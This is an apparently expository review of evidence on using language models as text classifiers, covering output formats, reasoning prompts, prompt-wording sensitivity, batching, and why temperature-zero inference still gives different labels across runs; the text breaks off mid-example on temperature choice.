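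Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, scored form and content separately for five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. The weakest models gave valid replies on 11 tasks without a decoding mask, and every model did so on all 14 with one. Content scores also improved, from 0.77 to 0.99 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, partly because the mask forced models to write prices as numbers rather than text. But the mask could not supply a missing step. When asked to search the web and send an email, the smallest Qwen model always requested only the search, which the schema allowed.

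### The cost of asking for a format

If the prompt causes most of the loss, the cause could be the format itself or just the longer instructions. To separate the two, Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same steps as the JSON prompt. On hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short "think step by step" prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose and 52.5% with JSON. Much of that drop came from replies that hit the output limit. GPT-4o-mini scored 28 points lower with JSON even when the limit was high enough that no reply was cut off, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% throughout.

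Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model, but their maths problems were easier on average and their schema had only two fields, while Fan's JSON instructions ran to 1,774 characters. The loss seems to come from combining a long schema with a hard problem. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 cases. A schema with a single label field is about as simple as a schema can be, so its main risk is that it leaves no room for reasoning.

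The output format can also affect which answer a model gives when several are correct. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models' answers to open requests such as "Name a tree" became more alike when the prompt asked for JSON or XML, but not when it asked for YAML or CSV. It is unclear whether this happens with three fixed labels. If it does, borderline reports would be the most likely to change.

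### Reasoning before the label

The result of the second comparison in the dispute, between a bare label and reasoning first, depends on the task. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested nine models on five classification datasets. One prompt asked for the label alone and another added "Let's think step by step". They ran each setting five times at a temperature of 0.9. The table gives average macro-F1 in percent for four of the models, first for the label alone and then with reasoning.

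| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 labels) | 80.9 → 81.5 | 78.3 → 83.9 | 81.5 → 84.4 | 87.9 → 86.7 |
| Question type (6 labels) | 82.9 → 71.5 | 81.8 → 76.0 | 83.6 → 86.9 | 92.6 → 92.3 |
| Sentiment (2 labels) | 91.2 → 90.9 | 92.9 → 90.6 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| Irony (2 labels) | 70.2 → 62.0 | 44.0 → 66.1 | 71.5 → 76.4 | 85.9 → 86.0 |
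| Sarcasm (2 labels) | 62.1 → 52.2 | 32.0 → 53.0 | 53.7 → 60.6 | 75.0 → 75.3 |

Reasoning helped seven of the nine models sort news by topic. It made almost no difference to sentiment classification, where every model already scored above 90%. When the task was to classify questions by whether they were about a person, a place, a number and so on, reasoning hurt all four small models and had little effect on most of the large ones.

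Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more useful for subjective tasks such as irony and sarcasm. Their results only partly support this, since step-by-step reasoning lowered the irony scores of five of the nine models. The biggest gains came from small models that had done worse than chance. On sarcasm, reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 32% to 59% but lowered Llama's from 78% to 56%. Both ended up not far above chance, so the reasoning does not seem to reflect much understanding of sarcasm.

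Longer reasoning raised scores for some large models. Kimi K2 scored 56.4 on sarcasm with the label alone, 57.2 with short reasoning and 68.9 with long reasoning. Qwen3-Max gained nothing from the extra length. More elaborate methods, which search a tree of partial arguments or take a vote among several arguments, often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. The tree search cut GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0. Longer replies are also less repeatable, which makes the study harder to reproduce.

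A schema can still let the model reason before choosing a label if a "reason" field comes before the "label" field. Alternatively, the model can answer freely and a second request can convert the reply to the required format. This doubles the number of requests, but on the reasoning benchmarks of Lee and colleagues it significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two, compared with asking for the format at once. A reasoning model asked for the label alone may still reason in hidden text.

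Reasoning might help with the incident reports when the label depends on a detail such as the sore wrist. None of these datasets is similar enough to the reports to settle this, so the company would have to try prompts with and without reasoning.

### Wording, label names and rigid scoring

Changing only the way a prompt asks for the answer can greatly change a model's score. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.263 on a set of questions about cause and effect when it had to answer yes or no, and 0.988 when it had to choose between A and B, which stood for the two possible directions of cause. The rest of the prompt was identical. Part of the difference comes from changing the label set, because a model can answer "no" to either direction but has to pick one when choosing between A and B.

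Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the answer format and the option labels. On a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored the options by probability. When they instead let the model write a reply and had another model judge whether it matched the right answer, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Under probability scoring, changing only the option labels from letters to numbers had reversed that ranking.

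Probability scoring measures the probability of one exact string, and a template can make that string unlikely without changing the answer the model would give. Text matching has a similar weakness. Tam and colleagues counted 43.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's maths replies as correct when they searched for one fixed closing phrase, and 75.5% when they had a model extract the answers.

Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On the science test, 86% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% were, so at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct for nearly half of the questions. This would matter to a company that acts on each incident report,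 even if its overall accuracy didn't change.

*JudgeSense* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that grade other models' answers. Because a grader chooses from a small set of labels, the paper treats the stability of its decisions as something to measure separately, and the same reasoning applies to a text classifier. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models each compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times per prompt. Two prompts with supposedly the same meaning led to the same majority verdict on eight of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and on seven for GPT-4.1-mini. One prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so wording alone may not explain the difference, and ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

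The effect of prompt wording depends heavily on the task. Tam and colleagues used nine prompt variants per task. When Claude 3 Haiku replied in JSON, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on sorting financial texts into five categories, but 27.2 points on a task about stereotypes. About 10% of its replies on the stereotype task failed to parse, which could explain some of the spread but hardly all of it.

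Label names and definitions can change the task. Yin and colleagues' older entailment model was far less accurate with dictionary definitions than with label names alone. In the incident example, a model might take "harm" to include the damaged storage rack, whereas "injury" clearly refers to people. If renaming the label improves the score, the reason may be that the new name describes the company's rule better.

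### Several texts in one prompt

Putting many texts into one prompt saves money because the script sends the instructions only once. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested eight hosted models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation, using 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. At 100 per prompt, six of the eight models stayed within two points of their accuracy on single tweets, and token costs fell by more than 80%.

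Above that size the models differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, and the Google and Alibaba models lost three to four points at 1,000 tweets. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points at 250 tweets or more, and many of their replies failed to parse. On one task, sorting tweets into six topics, several models were more accurate with larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing other tweets helped the models judge the boundaries between topics.

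Pipal and colleagues also asked for several classifications of each tweet at once. With 25 tweets per prompt, asking for ten classifications lowered performance by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano. Asking for 25 lowered it by between 1.6 and 6.1 points for most models. A prompt with only four classifications, padded to the same length with background text, did as well as the short version, so the loss came from the number of classifications rather than the length of the prompt. For 100,000 tweets and four classifications, putting 25 tweets and all four classifications in each prompt takes 4,000 requests instead of 400,000. They estimate that this cuts the cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

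Each prompt contained two labelled examples per category, so these prompts were not zero-shot. Repeating the examples with every tweet is expensive, so a company with a short zero-shot prompt would save a smaller share of its costs by putting many tweets in one prompt. The tweets were short, and each setting ran once, in a single shuffled order. At 1,000 tweets per prompt, the accuracy on some tasks comes from a single request.

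Batching also means that a report's label can depend on the other reports in the prompt. The experiment measured average accuracy, so it doesn't show how many individual labels changed. If the model returns a plain list and skips one report, every later label moves to the wrong report. Asking it to repeat each report's identification number next to the label makes such errors easy to catch.

### What a prompt ablation must hold fixed

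A prompt ablation changes one part of a prompt at a time to measure what that part does. Suppose the company wants to know whether a definition of harm improves the labels. It compares its old prompt with a new one that contains the definition, asks for a reason and uses a JSON schema. If accuracy rises, nobody can tell which of the three changes helped. Separate runs avoid this:

| Question | Only change to the reference prompt | What has to change with it |
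|---|---|---|
| Does a definition help? | Add "Any injury, however slight, counts as harm" | Nothing |
| Is it only the extra length? | Add an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead | Nothing |
| Does the label name matter? | Write "injury" for "harm" | The parser's list of labels |
| Does the order matter? | List "no evidence" first | Nothing |
| Does the mask matter? | None; the host enforces the JSON that the prompt already requests | Nothing |
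| Does reasoning help? | Ask for a "reason" field before "label" | The schema and the output limit |

Everything else should stay the same: the model snapshot, the reports, the number of reports per prompt, the decoding settings, the parser and the rule for invalid outputs. The reports should come from the development data, not the test split.

The company should then compare the two prompts report by report. Suppose the reference prompt labels 80 of 100 development reports correctly and the version with the definition labels 84 correctly. The new prompt might have corrected seven labels and introduced three errors. If the definition had no effect on accuracy, each of those ten changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about 34% of the time. A four-point gain on 100 reports is therefore weak evidence that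 the definition helps.

The company should also run the reference prompt twice without changing anything. If several labels differ between those two runs, some of the ten changes probably have nothing to do with the definition.

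## Why can temperature zero give different labels on the same input?

Temperature zero removes random sampling, so a reply can change only if the logits change. They change slightly on a busy server because computers round the result of every addition, and the server adds the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, this small change is enough to reverse their ranking and produce a different label.

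### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Adding a small number to a very large one can therefore lose the small one altogether. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by an American AI company from September 2025, gives this example:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 = 0
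0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) = 0.1
```

Writing out 10^20 + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits. The format in this example keeps about 16, so the sum rounds back to 10^20.

Chat models mostly run in shorter number formats, which save memory and time. A common one, BF16, keeps two or three significant digits, while FP32 keeps about seven. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders in both formats. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the step. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

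Each logit comes from a long series of such sums, many with thousands of terms. Changing the order of addition in any of them can change the logit's last digits.

### From server load to a different label

A server uses its GPU more efficiently by processing many requests together in a batch. These are separate requests, often from different users, unlike the prompts containing many tweets in Pipal and colleagues' experiments. The batch size can change with every token as new requests arrive and others finish.

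Each operation on the GPU runs as a kernel, a small program that divides the work among the processor's cores. The fastest division depends on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers per request on two cores. With one request in the batch, the kernel gives each core half of the numbers to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each core handles whole requests and computes ((a + b) + c) + d for each. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ.

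Matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales a vector by its average size) and attention (which combines information from the tokens so far) all involve sums of this kind. A language model repeats all three in every layer, so a difference in one layer carries over into the next.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result doesn't depend on which other requests are in the batch. Most standard kernels are not. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server can still be deterministic in the strict sense, because the same set of requests would always give the same results. But each user controls only their own request, so the rest of the batch is effectively random to them.

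Suppose the logits for the forklift report are 2.00 for "no" and 1.98 for "harm". If a different batch size lowers the first to 1.98 and raises the second to 1.99, the reply begins with "harm". With the logits of 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the reply would still begin with the same word after a shift of that size.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured how close the tokens have to be. It compared 32,640 token choices by a small Qwen model when each text was processed first alone and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices (0.19%). In all 62, the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05. If those two tokens were the only options, a gap of 0.05 would give them probabilities of about 51% and 49%. Of all the choices, 4.3% were that close, and batching changed about one in 23 of those. Processing each text alone a second time changed none.

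### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

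Only the kernels changed between the two tests, so this is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, though only for a single prompt. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a broader test with 3,380 questions in maths, general knowledge and programming, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU with vLLM, a widely used program for running open models. Restarting the program and sending the same questions in the same order changed 24.56% of the texts and 3.01% of the answers, and moved 1.38% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Sending the questions in a different order raised these figures to 29.00%, 3.57% and 1.72%. With batch-invariant kernels, all six figures fell to zero. A model run on one's own machine may therefore give different output for the same input, even if nobody else is using it.

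No simple rule predicts which batch sizes will change a reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model alone and in four different batches. In a batch of eight copies, the reply diverged from the original at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 it stayed the same. Getting the same text from a few repeated requests therefore doesn't show that the text will always be the same.

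A long reply is much more likely to change than a short one, because every token is another chance for a swap. If each token had the 0.19% chance measured in the small Qwen model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one swap in n tokens would be

```
1 - (1 - 0.0019)^n
```

This gives 0.2% for one token, 17% for 100 and 85% for 1,000. After the first swap, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the reply can be completely different. In one of Rane's maths problems, the first 46% of the reply matched the original. Then one extra word appeared in a restated sentence, and the final answer was 13 instead of 26.

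### Parallel execution, expert routing and caching

Parallel execution matters only because the way a kernel splits the work depends on the batch. A popular explanation is instead that several cores add their results to a shared total as each one finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core is fastest. This can happen on a GPU, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the kernels a model uses to generate text almost never work that way. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

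Expert routing may also cause different labels. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If a server limits how many tokens each expert can take from one batch, other users' tokens can cause a token to be sent to a different expert or skipped, which would change the logits far more than rounding does. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts, yet batch-invariant kernels were enough to make all of its replies identical, so routing doesn't necessarily add variation of its own. Rounding could still change which expert is chosen when two score almost equally. Outsiders can't tell whether a particular commercial host sets capacity limits, so they don't know whether routing adds variation in those models.

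Prefix caching reuses the computations for the beginning of a prompt that the server has seen before. It suits classification because every request starts with the same instructions, but it can change the order of the sums. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of an attention kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. It would process 128 tokens as four blocks, but if 80 of them are cached and 48 are new, some kernels process the two groups separately and use five blocks. Splitting a long prompt into chunks has a similar effect.

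Rane tested both of these features and five others that should not change the output in exact arithmetic. With prefix caching on, 1.62% of the answers switched between right and wrong, slightly less than the 1.72% that switched when the questions were reordered. None of the seven features changed measurably more answers than reordering did, and with batch-invariant kernels none changed a single token. Caching therefore causes the same kind of rounding differences, and turning it off while keeping standard kernels would not make the labels repeatable.

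Sometimes the labels differ because the full prompt has changed, even though the text to classify has not. The standard prompt format of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so a run that continues past midnight sends the model a different prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the date change caused up to 37.6% of replies to diverge in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence. They were comparing GPUs, so they could easily have mistaken this for a hardware effect.

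Padding, the filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long, can also change labels. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) changed about 10% of labels in an experiment with small classifiers just by varying the amount of padding. All of these changes came from models built on GPT-2, which had the padding on the left and included it when numbering word positions. Two newer models, Qwen3 and ModernBERT, changed no labels, so this is mainly a risk for older designs.

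### GPU type, GPU count and precision

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS), Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They kept the prompts the same and used greedy decoding. Two of the models were reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The other two could write up to 2,048.

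The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations on AIME, a set of 30 competition problems. It also shows the share of the 500 MATH500 problems on which the configurations didn't all produce the same text.

| Model | AIME accuracy, BF16 | AIME accuracy, FP32 | MATH500 texts differing, BF16 | MATH500 texts differing, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 0 | 99.6% | 5.8% |
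| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 0 | 100% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 90.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 77.6% | 9.2% |

For the first model, the study's main text gives 2.2%, but its appendix gives 5.8%. The study's summary describes the standard deviation of 9.15 points as variation of "up to 9%", which is easy to mistake for the gap between the best and worst runs. The figure is high in large part because the test is small, with each AIME problem worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

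Reasoning models are affected more, partly because their replies are so long. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens in these replies often have similar probabilities. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After such a split, the two replies can follow completely different reasoning. Under BF16, the length of the reasoning models' replies to the same AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

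GPU count, GPU type and batch size each had small effects that were not always consistent. The study measured how much the top token's probability varied before the texts diverged. Using four GPUs instead of two generally increased this variation on the L40S, but extra GPUs often reduced it on the A100. The variation was slightly larger on the A100 than on the L40S, and slightly larger with small batches than with large ones. Accuracy showed no clear pattern across these settings. The number format mattered far more. On MATH500, the first reasoning model's top probability typically varied by about 0.0035 in BF16 and 0.0005 in FP16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps about one more decimal digit.

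Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 to anyone who reports a single greedy run. Because FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, they also propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the problems diverged with it.

Higher precision makes rounding differences smaller and less likely to swap two tokens, but it doesn't remove them. Cooper and colleagues ran LayerCast's matrix multiplications in seven sizes on three types of GPU, and no size gave the same bits on all three. Different GPUs use different kernels, and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication round results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that fix the order of addition and avoid those circuits. These kernels gave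 identical results on all three types, and the model ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. The guarantee covers only the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers, so attention and the remaining operations could still differ.

Lower precision can also change labels in a repeatable way. Rane stored the model's intermediate results in FP8, an 8-bit format. With batch-invariant kernels, repeated runs of the unmodified model matched exactly, but switching to FP8 changed 3.91% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a commercial host moves a model to a different format or GPU, customers may see labels change and be unable to tell whether the cause was the move, server load or a model update.

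### The price of repeatable output

Batch-invariant kernels use one order of addition for every batch size, so they can't always use the fastest one. The reported cost varies enormously:

| Source | Model and test | Cost of batch invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short replies | 26 seconds became 55, then 42 with a better attention kernel |
| Zhao and colleagues | Models of up to several hundred billion parameters | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
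| Rane | Qwen3 4B on one desktop GPU | About 4% slower |

The first row comes from a demonstration that nobody had tuned for speed. A week or two later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. The other two rows differ mainly in model size and hardware. Rane calls his figure indicative because other programs were using the same GPU. Still, a company that classifies incident reports with a small model may lose very little speed by making its results repeatable, while a commercial host serving a very large model would lose much of its capacity.

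Other methods get the same effect faster. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but always give them a batch of the same shape. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates the replies in a batch of fixed size, filling any empty places with dummy requests. For one large model, generating the next token for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with this method. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a repeatable computation and redoes those that don't match. It runs the check only for requests that need repeatable output.

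Both of the main open programs, vLLM and SGLang, now include batch invariance. In vLLM, setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1 turns it on. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta, but it runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. The tested models include several mixtures of experts, among them DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. SGLang's equivalent option is --enable-deterministic-inference. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, it works with prefix caching for most of the available attention kernels, but not for the FlashInfer kernels.

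These settings make a model repeatable on one type of GPU with one version of the software. Someone who re-runs the study on other hardware may still get a few different labels. Customers of a hosted model can't turn the settings on and must use the host's choice of kernels.

### Agreement between runs on hosted models

The first large measurement of this problem came before anyone had established the cause. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave eight multiple-choice tasks to five hosted models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral). They ran each model on each task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, with and without examples in the prompt.

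They introduced two measures of agreement. TARr is the share of questions on which all ten raw replies were identical, character for character. TARa is the share on which all ten gave the same answer after parsing. Identical replies parse to identical answers, so TARr should never be higher than TARa. The table gives zero-shot percentages for three of the models, with TARa first and TARr second.

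| Task (number of options) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions (2) | 94.4 / 94.4 | 91.6 / 15.2 | 83.2 / 4.8 |
| Naming a shape from its code (10) | 91.6 / 91.6 | 45.6 / 0.8 | 39.2 / 5.6 |
| European history (4) | 94.5 / 94.5 | 74.5 / 17.0 | 53.9 / 6.1 |
| Accounting (4) | 81.9 / 49.3 | 71.3 / 4.3 | 57.8 / 2.1 |
| College maths (4) | 46.0 / 10.0 | 50.0 / 0.0 | 54.0 / 0.0 |

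GPT-4o almost never wrote the same text in all ten runs, but on the simplest task it gave the same answer every time for more than 90% of questions. On three of the tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates of text agreement and answer agreement were equal, so whenever its answers matched, its texts did too. One would expect this if its replies contained little more than the answer. Across all the tasks, longer replies were associated with lower agreement on both measures.

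TARa over ten runs is a strict standard because a single deviating run counts against a question. If each question had a 2% chance of an unusual answer in every run, two runs would agree on about 96% of the questions, but ten runs would all agree on only about 82%. So agreement rates are comparable only when they are based on the same number of runs.

The study also reports BestAcc, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and WorstAcc, which counts it as correct only if all ten did. These are easy to misread as the scores of the best and worst runs, but neither is the score of an actual run. If two runs each get 8 out of 10 questions right but miss different ones, BestAcc is 100% and WorstAcc is 60%, although both runs have an accuracy of 80%.

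In college maths, zero-shot GPT-4o had a BestAcc of 85%, a WorstAcc of 41% and a median accuracy of 59%. The largest gaps between BestAcc and WorstAcc, about 70 points, came from prompts with examples. Accuracy differed by at most about 15 points between actual runs. In their discussion, Atil and colleagues mistakenly present one BestAcc-WorstAcc gap of 72 points as a difference between runs. Zhao and colleagues later cited the 70 points as a gap between observed outcomes.

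When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own GPUs, without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, its output was identical every time. The hosted copy of the same model had given ten identical replies to only 3% of the college maths questions. They suspected that batching, caching and prompt splitting caused the variation, and the later experiments on open models support this.

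The problem persists in newer models than the ones in that study. The 2026 study *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that GPT-4o-mini's repeated verdicts changed 13.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 2.8% of the time at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of 29 questions, with a rate of 50% on one of them.

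*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) had DeepSeek-V4 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, repeat a labelling task. It measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Kappa stayed at about 0.77 to 0.80 as the temperature went from 0 to 1. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.78 would mean that two runs agree on 89% of the texts. So temperature zero did little to improve agreement here, probably because the model writes a long text before each label, and two runs can diverge at many points in it.

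### One-token labels

If the label is a single token and the model outputs it immediately after processing the prompt, rounding can affect only that one choice, with no earlier output tokens to influence it. Processing each prompt alone, which is the first half of Zhao and colleagues' method, would then be enough to protect the label from the effects of other users' requests. A mask that enforces a JSON format adds few further risks, because rounding can't change the output wherever the mask permits only one token. Putting 25 reports in one prompt loses part of this advantage, because the model then predicts each label after the first from text that includes the earlier labels.

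Kasa and colleagues made the closest measurement on labels alone. They trained 180 small classifiers, using architectures such as BERT and GPT-2, and then ran them under different conditions. In FP32, changing the batch size changed no labels. In BF16, it changed some, mainly where the top two labels were nearly tied. The probabilities were less stable than the labels, moving by up to 56.7 percentage points. That would matter to a company that has a person check every report with a confidence below 80%. These were trained classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to zero-shot chat models.

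Rane's results by task also suggest that shorter outputs change less often. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the seven features that should not affect the output flipped at most 0.41% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. On MATH500, where answers involve long derivations, they flipped between 4.53% and 6.53%. The model could write a short text before its answer on MMLU, so a bare label would probably change even less often.

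The number of changed labels also limits how far accuracy can move. Let b be the number of reports that the first run labels correctly and the second doesn't, c the number for which it is the other way round, and d the number on which the two runs give different labels. Then

```
|accuracy 1 - accuracy 2| = |b - c| / n  ≤  d / n
```

If two runs agree on 980 of 1,000 reports, d is 20 and their accuracies differ by at most 2 points. The actual difference will usually be smaller. If all 20 changes were between right and wrong, and equally likely to go either way, the difference would typically be four or five reports, or 0.4 to 0.5 points. With three labels, some changes may be from one wrong label to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

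Macro-F1 can change more than accuracy if one label is rare. In the confusion table for the 100 incident reports, the classifier found four of the ten injuries. Suppose a second run changes only the forklift report's label, from "no harm" to "harm". Accuracy rises from 0.84 to 0.85, but F1 for "harm" rises from 0.50 to 0.59 and macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. A reader could mistake this three-point gain in macro-F1 for the effect of a better prompt, even though it came from one near tie.

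Two runs, like two prompts, can have the same accuracy and still give different labels. When Rane switched to FP8 storage with standard kernels, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong compared with one of the original runs, so accuracy barely changed. Runs therefore need the same item-by-item comparison as prompts, and one pair of runs is too few. Among three runs of his unmodified model, correctness differed on 25 of the 3,380 questions for one pair and on 62 for another. He recommends at least three runs, some with the requests in a different order.

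If the model returns token probabilities, they can help predict which labels might change. Rane ranked the questions by how close the top two tokens were in probability at the least certain points of the reply, and the closest tenth accounted for 70% of the changes. For a one-token label, the company can look at the gap between the two most probable labels and have a person check the reports where it is smallest.

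## Should temperature be zero, and what if it cannot be set?

Temperature zero is a reasonable default for a classifier that writes one short label. It returns the label the model rates highest and removes most of the variation between runs. It can change the measured accuracy, but it does not make that figure a more precise estimate of accuracy on other texts. By late 2026 many users no longer have the choice, because many leading hosted models reject the setting, ignore it, or support it only with reasoning turned off.

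### The case for zero

The practical argument is stability. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, temperature zero made GPT-4o-mini's verdicts far more consistent, though it helped GPT-4.1-mini much less.

There is also an argument from accuracy. Let each incident label be a single token, and let the model give "harm" a probability of 0.6, "no harm" 0.3 and "no evidence" 0.1. Assume too that the model is calibrated, so that labels with a probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks "harm" and is right 60% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 picks each label as often as its probability, so its chance of being right is

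```
0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46
```

If the model's probabilities are calibrated, sampling a label never gives higher expected accuracy than choosing the most probable one, because the expected accuracy of sampling is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at most the largest probability. A fine-tuned encoder always returns its top label, so sampling the chat model's labels would put the chat model at a disadvantage in a comparison.

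This argument is weaker for a reasoning model. Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which may lead to a different label from the one most lines of reasoning would reach. A model could write "no harm" at temperature zero and "harm" in 70% of sampled replies to the same report.

### Miller's case against zero

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises researchers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Measured accuracy is then uncertain because other questions might have been easier or harder, and because the model might have answered the same questions differently.

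Let x be the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly. For n questions with K sampled answers each, the variance of the average score is

```
( Var(x) + E[x(1 - x)] / K ) / n
```

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and x(1 − x) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the second term. Temperature zero removes that term, but it also changes x, which becomes 1 if the correct label is the model's top label and 0 otherwise.

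Miller's first example is a true-or-false test with one-token answers, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean of x is 1/2 and the mean of x² is 1/3, so

```
Var(x)        = 1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12
E[x(1 - x)]   = 1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6
Per question  = 1/12 + 1/(6K)
```

At temperature zero, the model gets every question with x above 1/2 right and the rest wrong. Half the scores are 1 and half are 0, so the variance is 1/4. Repeating the questions doesn't reduce the variance, because the answers don't change.

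| Setting | Variance per question | Standard error with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0, any number of repeats | 0.250 | 1.58 points |
| T = 1, one sample | 0.250 | 1.58 points |
| T = 1, two samples | 0.167 | 1.29 points |
| T = 1, six samples | 0.111 | 1.05 points |
| T = 1, exact probabilities | 0.083 | 0.91 points |

Miller says temperature zero triples the minimum variance, comparing the first row with the last. The first two rows are equal, so a researcher who can do only one run loses no precision here by choosing zero. Researchers who could have taken several samples or read the token probabilities do lose precision. Temperature zero can still mislead readers, because two identical runs look very precise even though the standard error is no smaller.

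In the second example, x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the average accuracy at temperature 1 is 2/3. At temperature zero it is the share of questions with x above 1/2:

```
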